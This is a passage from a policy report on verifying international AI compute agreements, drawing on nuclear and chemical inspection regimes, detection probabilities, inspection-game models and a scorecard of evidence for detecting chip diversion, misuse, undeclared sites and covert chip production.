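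While the treaty was still under negotiation, West Germany, Japan and other countries worried that inspections would raise their nuclear industries' costs and expose trade secrets while American competitors went uninspected. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to accept IAEA safeguards on all American nuclear activities except those with direct significance for national security. The offer addressed the commercial complaint in principle, but the IAEA has selected so few American facilities for inspection that the burden has stayed very unequal.

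There is a good argument for keeping inspections concentrated in countries without nuclear weapons, where they do more to prevent the weapons from spreading. The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, so if a few kilograms of plutonium were found missing from a civilian store there, the world would learn little about whether either country could build one.

This argument would not carry over to compute. Epoch AI estimates that American and Chinese owners hold more than three quarters of the world's AI computing power. If both governments could choose which data centres to offer, inspectors would have assured access to less than a quarter of the total, and the countries best able to carry out a large forbidden training run would face the fewest checks.

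### How the OPCW selects chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a different approach, at least for civilian industry. It covers thousands of plants that make neither weapons nor chemicals on the treaty's control lists, but whose equipment a state could adapt to do so. The OPCW can inspect only a small share of them each year, so the treaty's verification annex requires it to select plants by a weighted random draw. A plant's chance of selection depends on the need to spread inspections evenly around the world, what the OPCW knows about the plant, and proposals from member states, once the members have agreed how to use such proposals.

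The treaty also limits the burden of inspections. A plant site may receive at most two of these inspections a year. A state may receive at most 20 a year, or three plus 5% of the number of sites it has declared, whichever is lower. The state limit also counts inspections of plants that make the least restricted of the listed chemicals, and its effect depends heavily on the size of the country's industry.

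| Declared plant sites | Most inspections in a year | Share of sites inspected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

Suppose a state is secretly making weapons at one of its plants, and each plant is equally likely to be chosen for inspection. If the state receives the maximum number of inspections, the chance that inspectors visit that plant within five years is 67% if it has 20 plants and 10% if it has 1,000. The limit spares large industrial countries from hosting hundreds of visits, but it gives their neighbours less assurance about them.

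The random draw has advantages, though. No plant can count on avoiding inspection, and a government whose plant is drawn cannot easily claim that somebody accused it. The OPCW can also weight the draw by plant characteristics, so that it inspects plants with equipment useful for weapons more often without naming a suspicious country. For data centres, the equivalent weights might be the number of chips, the speed of the network between them and how much of the site's activity has no reliable record.

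### Equal burden and equal assurance

Suppose state A has 1,000,000 registered chips, state B has 50,000, and a serious violation is the diversion of 10,000. Those 10,000 would be 1% of A's chips but 20% of B's. If inspectors check $n$ chips at random and always recognise a missing or false one, their chances of detecting the violation are

$$1-0.99^{n} \text{ in A} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-0.8^{n} \text{ in B}$$

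For a 90% chance in each state, they need about 229 checks in A and 11 in B, or 240 altogether. If they split the 240 equally, they have a 70% chance in A and are nearly certain to succeed in B. Equal burden and equal assurance are therefore different standards, and a treaty that promises "equal treatment" without specifying which leaves the parties to argue about it later.

A third way to divide the 240 checks is to catch the most violations on average. If A and B are equally likely to cheat, this means 216 checks in A and 24 in B, because the first checks in B are so productive.

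| Rule | Checks in A | Checks in B | Detection in A | Detection in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal burden | 120 | 120 | 70% | Nearly 100% | 85% |
| Equal assurance | 229 | 11 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Most violations caught | 216 | 24 | 89% | 99.5% | 94% |

The case for equal burden is mainly political. Anyone can count visits, so no government has to trust the inspectorate's statistics, and each side can tell its legislature that the other accepted the same terms. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. This equal quota was easy to defend because the treaty also set the same limits on both sides' nuclear forces, so an equal number of visits gave them roughly equal assurance. Equal visits would not give equal assurance to parties with very different numbers of chips.

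Equal assurance fits the purpose of verification better, since other governments want to know whether 10,000 chips are missing, not how long inspectors spent looking. It also places almost the same burden on each state relative to its number of chips. In the example, inspectors check about one chip in 4,400 in A and one in 4,500 in B. State A gets 20 times as many checks because it has 20 times as many chips.

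But checking every selected chip in person could require too many visits. If A's chips are spread evenly over 1,000 data centres, 229 randomly chosen chips will be at about 205 different sites, about ten times the 20 visits that the chemical treaty would allow. A compute agreement with a similar limit would need to make most of its checks remotely, such as by measuring signal delay, and save its visits for chips that failed to respond.

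### How much does suspicion help?

We have so far assumed that A and B are equally likely to cheat. Advocates of risk-based inspection would say this ignores useful information, because some governments are much less trustworthy than others.

Knowing which state is more likely to cheat helps inspectors little when they check declared chips. If they think B is ten times as likely to cheat as A, the split that catches the most violations changes from 216 checks in A and 24 in B to 206 and 34. If they think A is ten times as likely, it changes to 226 and 14. Either way, only ten of the 240 checks move, and the overall chance of catching a violation rises by less than one percentage point. The gain is small because the neutral split already gives high detection in both states.

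Beliefs about who is more likely to cheat would matter more with a tighter budget. If inspectors could make only 24 checks in total and correctly thought A was ten times as likely to cheat, acting on that belief would raise their overall chance of detection from about 17% to 22%. Even then, they might do better to ask for more money than to defend a ranking of governments by honesty.

The ranking could also reinforce itself. Inspectors who visit a country more often will find more mislabelled servers and missing paperwork there, even if its operators are no more careless than those elsewhere. If the inspectorate treated those findings as evidence of risk, the country would receive still more visits. Inspectors can partly correct for this by comparing problems per check instead of total problems, and by always choosing some visits by an unweighted draw.

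Suspicion is harder to avoid in the search for undeclared data centres, because inspectors have no list to sample from and have to follow leads. A rule that gave every country the same number of searches would send analysts to places with no leads and delay the investigation of real leads elsewhere. A fair inspectorate would instead apply the same standard of evidence to every country. For example, if an unexplained 10 MW building with a row of cooling towers justified questions in one country, it should justify them in any other.

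### The United States and China

The two standards differ greatly when applied to the two countries with the most advanced AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own about 14.3 million H100-equivalents and that Chinese owners have 1.12 million. If we treat each H100-equivalent as one chip and again assume a violation involves 10,000 chips, a 90% chance of detection requires about 3,300 checks on the American chips and 257 on the Chinese ones, a ratio of about 13 to 1.

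An American senator would find that ratio hard to defend at home. But if each side accepted half of the inspections, inspectors would have only a 71% chance of noticing that 10,000 American chips were missing and would be almost certain to notice the same loss in China, which a Chinese negotiator would have good reason to reject. The figures are rough because they count chips by owner rather than location and the Chinese total may leave out smuggled chips, but no plausible correction would bring the two countries' figures close together.

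The imbalance probably runs the other way for undeclared sites. Open-source searches depend on permits and company statements, and much less of this material is public in China. Inspectors would need to search more in China to be equally confident that neither country had a secret site, and the Chinese government could easily see that as an accusation. Negotiators might trade more chip checks in the United States for more searches for hidden sites in China, so that each country faced more inspection where its rival had more reason to worry.

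### Small states and competing companies

A state with 5,000 chips cannot divert 10,000, so a strict reading of equal assurance would give it no checks. A violator could still collect chips from several such states. Suppose 20 states have 5,000 chips each and 500 disappear from each state. If inspectors treat the group as a single pool of 100,000 chips, 22 random checks, or about one per state, give them a 90% chance of noticing. To have the same chance of detecting the loss in each state separately, they need 22 checks in every state, or 440 in total.

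Pooling is far cheaper and hardly disturbs anyone, but it provides very little information about any particular member of the group, since a single check would miss the loss 90% of the time. It also works only if every member keeps reporting its chips. Relief for small states went too far in the original version of the small quantities protocol, which leaves the IAEA unable to draw a conclusion. Exempting small states from a chip registry would be worse, since chips are easy to move and an exempt country would be an attractive place to send them.

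Some small countries host data centres for foreign companies. If an agreement assigned chips to the country where they are installed, the host would face inspections and any accusations over equipment it neither owns nor controls. If it assigned them to the owner's country, inspectors would still need the host's permission to enter. Assigning chips by location makes equal assurance easier to calculate, because inspectors visit buildings, but the host would need a way to hold the owner responsible for missing chips.

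Every inspection takes up a company's staff time and may expose something to a rival, so a developer inspected more often than its competitors is at a disadvantage even if it has nothing to hide. This can happen even when inspectors apply the same detection standard to every company. Suppose one company has 500,000 chips at five large sites and another has 50,000 at 50 small ones. For a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips, inspectors need to check about 114 chips at the first company and 11 at the second. The 114 chips are all at the same five sites, while the 11 are likely to be at ten different ones, so the smaller company would receive twice as many visits.

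Inspectors could reduce the difference by selecting several chips at each site they visit, but they would then be more likely to miss a theft concentrated at a few sites they did not visit. Funding the visits with a fee on every registered chip would be simpler, because the larger company would cover most of the cost. A fee would not compensate either company for lost secrets, so the inspectorate would still need to limit what its staff may see, with the same limits at every company.

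### Why export controls are different

American export controls deliberately treat countries differently. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into close allies that could buy advanced chips almost freely, a large middle group that could buy only limited quantities, and rivals such as China that could not buy them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the controls on China remained. Nvidia's tracking requirement and the Chip Security Act also concern only chips abroad.

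Such distinctions make sense for export controls. Investigators looking for chips bound for China will find more of them at a reseller in Southeast Asia than at an American university. The United States can also set conditions on what its companies sell without anyone else's agreement. Treating a buyer in Malaysia differently from a data centre in Virginia isn't discrimination in the sense that matters for a treaty, because the two never accepted the same obligations.

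Because a compute agreement between governments would create those shared obligations, the export-control system would be an awkward basis for it. The system's software, location servers and trained officials would be useful, but its records would cover chips that had left the United States. An inspectorate that started from those records would know less about data centres in the United States, whose companies own most of the world's chip supply, than about those in countries that buy American chips.

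## Combining the measures into a judgement of the regime

A government deciding whether to trust a compute agreement would have many figures, such as a detection probability for missing chips, a false alarm rate for power meters and a minimum facility size for satellite searches. The strength of the whole regime depends on whether the checks fail for the same reasons, which way of cheating a violator would choose, and what happens after an alarm, so the government could not simply average the figures.

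### When several checks are better than one

Suppose three methods each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, so together they detect it 87.5% of the time. For any number of independent methods with detection probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_k$, the combined probability is

$$P = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$$

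If all three methods fail for the same reason, a violation that escapes one also escapes the others, and the combined probability of detection stays at 50%. Real methods probably fall between this case and full independence. If they succeed or fail together in half of all cases and are independent in the rest, the combined probability is 69%.

Wasil and colleagues hope that the strengths of some methods will cover the weaknesses of others. But they also list ways to evade each method, and some of these could defeat several methods at once. For example, a data centre inside a power station would need no separate grid connection, and the station's heat might hide it from infrared cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.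 A state could therefore power a large secret site without using the grid, and building it underground would also make it harder to see by satellite.

Baker and colleagues describe their six proposed layers of verification as "largely independent", but their list of unsolved problems shows that some layers share weak points. Network taps and physical sensors would both need small trusted clusters to analyse what they record, so a flaw in the clusters could undermine both. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews both work less well if few people know about the violation and all of them are loyal. Power meters and whistleblower programmes share far fewer weak points, so combining them probably helps more than combining two kinds of sensor.

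### The path a violator would choose

A violator needs only one way of cheating that works, so a high average detection probability is weak evidence that the regime is effective. But the way least likely to be detected may also be the hardest to carry out, so it is not always the regime's weakest point.

Listner and colleagues allow for this in their model of a state's routes to a nuclear weapon. The easiest path gets a value of 1, and a path with twice the total grade for difficulty, time and cost is worth half as much to the state. The table applies this method to three ways of breaking a compute rule. The values and detection probabilities are invented, and the state loses 1 if it is caught.

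| Path | Value if it succeeds | Detection probability | State's expected payoff | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of declared chips | 1 | 60% | −0.20 | 50% |
| Undeclared data centre | 0.5 | 30% | +0.05 | 33% |
| Covert chip factory | 0.1 | 10% | −0.01 | 9% |

The state would build the undeclared data centre, even though inspectors are less likely to find the factory. Raising the detection probability for misuse from 60% to 90% would raise the average across the three paths from 33% to 43%, but the state would still build the undeclared data centre. Raising the detection probability for that data centre from 30% to 34% would make all three paths unattractive.

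Listner and colleagues also turn the result into a single effectiveness score. It ranges from 0%, when the state violates with no chance of detection, to 100%, when the state complies and there are no false alarms. If a detected violation counts as half as bad as an undetected one, the regime in the table scores 15%. After the four-point improvement, the state complies and the score rises to nearly 100%. This jump makes sense because the regime's purpose is to prevent violations, but it also makes the score fragile. If the state feared the penalty slightly less than the experts assumed, the same regime would score very low.

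Inspectors also have to decide whether to spread their effort or concentrate it. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* shows that they should spread their checks over all the inspected parties if each additional check adds less than the one before, as with random counts of chips. If effort achieves little until there is a lot of it, they should concentrate on one party chosen at random. Re-running declared work may be an example, because half a trusted cluster might verify nothing. A treaty that fixes each party's share of the inspection effort in advance could therefore waste much of it.

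### Sorting real alerts from false ones

Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 cases, of which 10 are violations. Their method detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant cases. It produces 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so about 15% of the alerts are real. If there were only one violation, the share would be under 2%. Nobody knows how common violations of a compute rule would be, so inspectors could not say in advance how likely an alert was to be real.

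Combining methods can make this problem better or worse, depending on how many of them must flag a case before inspectors act. The next table shows the results for the same 1,000 cases using three independent methods, each with a 50% detection probability and a 5% false alarm rate.

| Inspectors act if | Violations flagged, out of 10 | Compliant cases flagged, out of 990 | Share of alerts that are real |
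|---|---|---|---|
| Any method raises an alarm | 8.8 | 141 | 6% |
| At least two do | 5 | 7 | 41% |
| All three do | 1.3 | 0.1 | 91% |

The combined detection probability of 87.5% applies only to the first row, where inspectors have to follow up about 150 alerts. If they wait until two methods agree, they have only 12 alerts to follow up, but they detect no more violations than one method would find alone.

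A sensible compromise is to let any method start an inquiry but require much stronger evidence for an accusation. For an accusation in the first example to be 90% likely to be correct, the inquiry would have to clear about 49 of the 50 false alerts and keep all 9 real ones. It would also need a different kind of evidence, because a second look at the same power readings would probably repeat the same mistake. The inquiry would have to be quick as well, because one team spending three days on each of the 59 alerts would take almost six months, while a site with 1,000 H100s could complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in 29 days.

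The inspected party may also try to exploit the limit on false alarms. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers detectors for the antineutrinos that reactors emit. Inspectors must keep the false alarm rate below 5%, so the host country can choose an arrangement that forces them to set the alarm threshold as high as possible, which lowers their chance of detecting a diversion. The study is therefore based on the arrangement that is worst for the inspectors. A data centre operator could do something similar by running unusually erratic lawful work, so a power meter's detection probability should be based on the permitted workload that makes violations hardest to detect.

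### What deters a violator

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector and a party that may want to break the rules. The US arms control agency commissioned studies of such games in the early 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour, with catching violators as a secondary aim.

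In the simplest version of the model, which Listner and colleagues use, a state gains $d$ if it cheats undetected and loses $b$ if inspectors catch it. On average, the state loses by cheating if the probability of detection is above $d/(d+b)$.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make compliance less attractive. In *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), a compliant state loses $f$ when inspectors wrongly accuse it, which happens with probability $\alpha$. The detection probability then has to exceed

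$$\frac{d+f\alpha}{d+b}$$

Suppose an operator's gain from an undetected violation equals the penalty for being caught, and a false accusation harms the operator half as much as a correct one. With no false alarms, inspectors must detect more than 50% of violations to deter them. A 5% chance of a false alarm raises this to 51%. But in a long audit, an honest operator could have a 68% chance of failing at least one check, and if every failure led to an accusation, inspectors would need to detect 67% of violations.

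Avenhaus also finds that false alarms can tempt the inspectorate to stop inspecting. If every state complied, inspections would produce nothing but false alarms, so the inspectorate would do better to stay at home. Once it did, cheating would pay again. The game therefore settles at a point where the state sometimes cheats, with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{c-a}{e}\cdot\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}}$$

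where $1-\beta$ is the detection probability, $e$ is the cost of a false alarm to the inspectorate, and $c-a$ is how much better off it is if it detects a violation than if it misses one. If detecting a violation is worth ten times the cost of a false alarm, a 90% detection probability and a 5% false alarm probability leave about a 0.6% chance of cheating.

The inspectorate can remedy this by publicly committing to always inspect and announcing how strict its test will be. If the test is strict enough and the state believes the announcement, the state complies. A compute inspectorate could make this commitment credible with guaranteed funding and a published false alarm rate, while keeping secret which chips it will check. But choosing the lowest possible false alarm rate would be a mistake, because setting a given instrument to raise fewer false alarms also makes it miss more violations.

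*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines inspections as effective if they cause the state to comply, and efficient if they do so at the lowest cost. By this definition, raising the detection probability from 60% to 90% does not make inspections more effective if 50% is enough to deter the state. In practice, an inspectorate would want a wide margin, because it can only guess how much a government values a forbidden AI model or fears sanctions.

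Two governments may also differ in how much they could gain by cheating. Avenhaus and Canty (2011), in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, look for a rational way to divide inspections between states based on deterrence. This requires estimating how tempted each state is to cheat, and a supposedly neutral inspectorate would find such estimates awkward to publish. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that some IAEA administrators wanted to use one technical figure for states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem".

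### Late detection, fixed quotas and missing penalties

A regime can eventually detect every violation and still fail to deter them. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a facility that inspectors check thoroughly at the end of each year. A violator gains more the longer it goes undetected, and is penalised once detected. If the penalty exceeds what it could gain in a whole year, the annual check is enough to deter it. Otherwise, inspectors need to make extra visits during the year to detect violations sooner.

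Suppose inspectors can make one visit during the year, at the end of the first, second or third quarter. Without it, a violator who starts in January goes undetected for 12 months. If inspectors choose the date at random with the best odds (one third, one half and one sixth), the expected delay falls to 5.5 months, whenever in the first half of the year the violator starts. If the violator can watch for the visit and start straight afterwards, the lowest average delay inspectors can achieve is six months. If the visit reveals a violation only half the time, the expected delay with a random date is eight months. In this example, making the visit more reliable shortens the delay more than keeping its date secret.

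A developer gains little from a forbidden training run until the model is good enough, and then it gains nearly everything it wanted. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) allows for a similar pattern in the nuclear case, where a state can divert material repeatedly and gets the highest reward once it has enough for a bomb. A government that is 90% of the way through a run therefore has a much stronger reason to continue than it had to start.

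*Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2018) treats any detection after a critical time as a failure, which suits compute better. It compares a fixed number of inspections with a number that is fixed only on average. The fixed number loses its deterrent effect, because a state that has seen the last inspection of the year knows that no more are coming. The same problem could arise at a chemical plant that has received its maximum of two inspections by June. If inspectors instead had a 25% chance of visiting every month, regardless of earlier visits, they would average three visits a year and the state could never rule out another. The drawback is that their workload would be uneven, with six or more visits in about one year in 20.

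An alarm also has to lead to a penalty. If a violator loses nothing when detection is late or other governments do not respond, it will be deterred only if

$$P(\text{detected}) \times P(\text{in time}) \times P(\text{response}) > \frac{d}{d+b}$$

where each later probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With a 90% chance of detection, a 60% chance that it comes in time and a 50% chance of a response, the product is 27%. That would deter a state whose possible loss is four times its possible gain, but not one for which they are equal. Improving detection to 99% would raise the product only to about 30%, while making a response certain would raise it to 54%.

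### Figures that mislead

Inspectorates can most easily report what they have done, such as visits made or satellite images bought. These counts can rise, as the IAEA's did at enrichment plants, without showing whether inspectors met their goals. The targets Arno described for undeclared activities have the same weakness.

The number of violations found is also a poor measure of how well a regime works. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus explains why revenue from fines is a poor test of inspection. If there were one inspector, many passengers would travel without a ticket and the inspector would collect plenty of fines. If inspectors checked everybody, nobody would dodge the fare and there would be no fines. Likewise, a chip inspectorate that finds no violations may have deterred them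 or failed to detect them.

A coverage figure misleads when it leaves out undeclared chips. If inspectors can account for 98% of declared chips, but a tenth of all chips are undeclared, they can account for only about 88% of the total. The undeclared chips are also the ones a violator would most want to use. Even a figure for "all chips" depends on which chips the definition includes. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, so a regime that followed their definition could report full coverage while someone trained a model on gaming hardware.

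A clean record can be just as misleading. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found that the strongest inspection systems for non-proliferation, arms limitation and test bans had detected every known attempt at a serious violation, but there were only a few. A system that caught three out of three attempts could still have a true detection rate as low as 29%, and nobody can count the attempts that remained secret.

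The weights in a composite score are judgements that the score itself doesn't show. *Establishing Antineutrino-Based Safeguards for Advanced Nuclear Reactors Using the State-Level Concept* (Dunbrack, Bravo and Erickson, 2023) proposes calculating a target detection probability from the six factors that the IAEA considers for each state. In its example, three factors have a weight of zero. The other three have values of 90%, 90% and 50%, and their weights give a target of 82%. Different weights for these three could give any target from 50% to 90%. The method is at least open about its weights, but for a compute regime it would be safer to publish the separate figures.

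### Testing the inspectors

Staging violations would give the best evidence of how well inspectors detect them. In 2018 the IAEA still listed the ability to determine detection probabilities among its top research priorities, so a new compute inspectorate should not expect to calculate them all from theory.

In a blind test, a separate team stages a violation without telling the inspectors when or where. With an operator's consent, the team might replace 50 chips with replicas before a visit, or hide an hour of training in a workload declared as inference. It could also set up a small data centre and leave it off the list given to satellite analysts. It would first give both governments a sealed description of the test, so that nobody mistook it for real cheating.

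Inspectors would have to pass 29 tests in a row to show with 95% confidence that they detect at least 90% of a certain kind of violation. Showing at the same confidence level that the false alarm rate is below 1% would take 299 compliant cases without an alarm. Running this many tests is feasible for chip counts and power meters, but staging 29 secret data centres would be very expensive.

Blind tests can also show whether methods fail together. Suppose two methods each detect 20 of 40 staged violations. If their failures were independent, about 10 violations would escape both methods. If 18 escape both, the methods have a common weakness, and their combined detection probability is 55% instead of 75%. Inspectors should therefore try every method on the same staged violations where they can, and record each method's results separately.

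An independent "red team" looks for a violation that nobody has planned for, rather than staging one that the inspectorate already has in mind. Wasil and colleagues call for such exercises on whole verification regimes, and Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or a public contest could test individual proposals. A whole-regime exercise is better for finding the regime's weakest point, since a team that cannot defeat the chip registry may turn to older chips that were never on it.

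The result of a red-team test depends on how capable the team is. Ansari distinguishes between commercial violators, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. A seal that defeats a smuggler may not stop a national laboratory, so inspectors should report separate results for each type of opponent. He also argues that hardware must show evidence of tampering but need not be tamper-proof. Testers could then count a broken seal as a success for the inspectors if the inspectors noticed it in time.

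An outside audit would check the inspectorate's own reports. Auditors could take a sample of objectives marked as attained and look for the evidence, recalculate coverage with undeclared chips included, and check how long alarms had remained unresolved. In a US–Chinese agreement, each government could appoint half of the auditors, so that neither would have to rely on the inspectorate's account of its own work. The auditors would have to keep what they saw confidential.

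All of this can begin before there is a complete agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can quickly expand. A pilot at a few volunteer data centres could produce the first real error rates, though volunteers are unlikely to behave like determined violators.

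### A scorecard for compute

The scorecard summarizes the published evidence on four ways of breaking a compute rule. "Size" is the smallest violation the evidence covers, and "time" is how long detection takes. "Unknown" means that no published figure supports an entry.

| Violation | Size | Time | Detection probability | False alarms | Cost | Intrusiveness | Evenness of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
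| Diversion | 10,000 chips, assumed for planning | Unknown | Unknown; planners assume 90% | Unknown | $2.5–12.5 million a year for location servers | Low for location checks, higher for visits | Uneven: US tracking rules cover only chips abroad |
| Misuse | Unknown | One day, in simulation | At least 87%, in simulation | 0.1% a day, in simulation | Unknown | Low for power meters, high for re-running work | Unknown |
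| Undeclared sites | About 10 MW, if nobody hides the site | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Low for satellites, high for entering buildings | Uneven: open sources reveal more in the United States than in China |
| Covert chip production | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | High: inspectors need access to factories | Unknown |

Sixteen of the 28 cells are unknown, and most of the others contain estimates, assumptions or simulations. The three performance figures in the misuse row, which looks the most complete, all come from one simulated study of site power. The cost figure for location servers excludes visits, and the 90% figure for diversion is a target planners used to calculate sample sizes.

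The row for covert chip production is the emptiest, although the problem may be the least urgent. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced chips infeasible today, and they propose tracking every chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its data centre. But they assess only technical feasibility, not whether governments or companies would accept the tracking. A state with its own chip industry might also under-report the output of a known factory, which a search for secret factories would not reveal.

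Expert rankings cannot fill the gaps. Scher ranks 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research by priority, based on an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. Such a list can help governments decide what to develop first, but it does not show how often any of the methods would work.

The four rows should not be added up, because a good result for diversion cannot make up for a bad one for undeclared sites. The same entry can also be worse under one rule than under another. A hidden site just below 10 MW would need about 290 days to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, but only three days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. The longer period gives informants and intelligence agencies a reasonable chance to expose the site. On present evidence, an agreement with the higher threshold might be verifiable if governments accepted considerable uncertainty, while one with the lower threshold would depend mostly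 on finding all existing chips before the agreement began.
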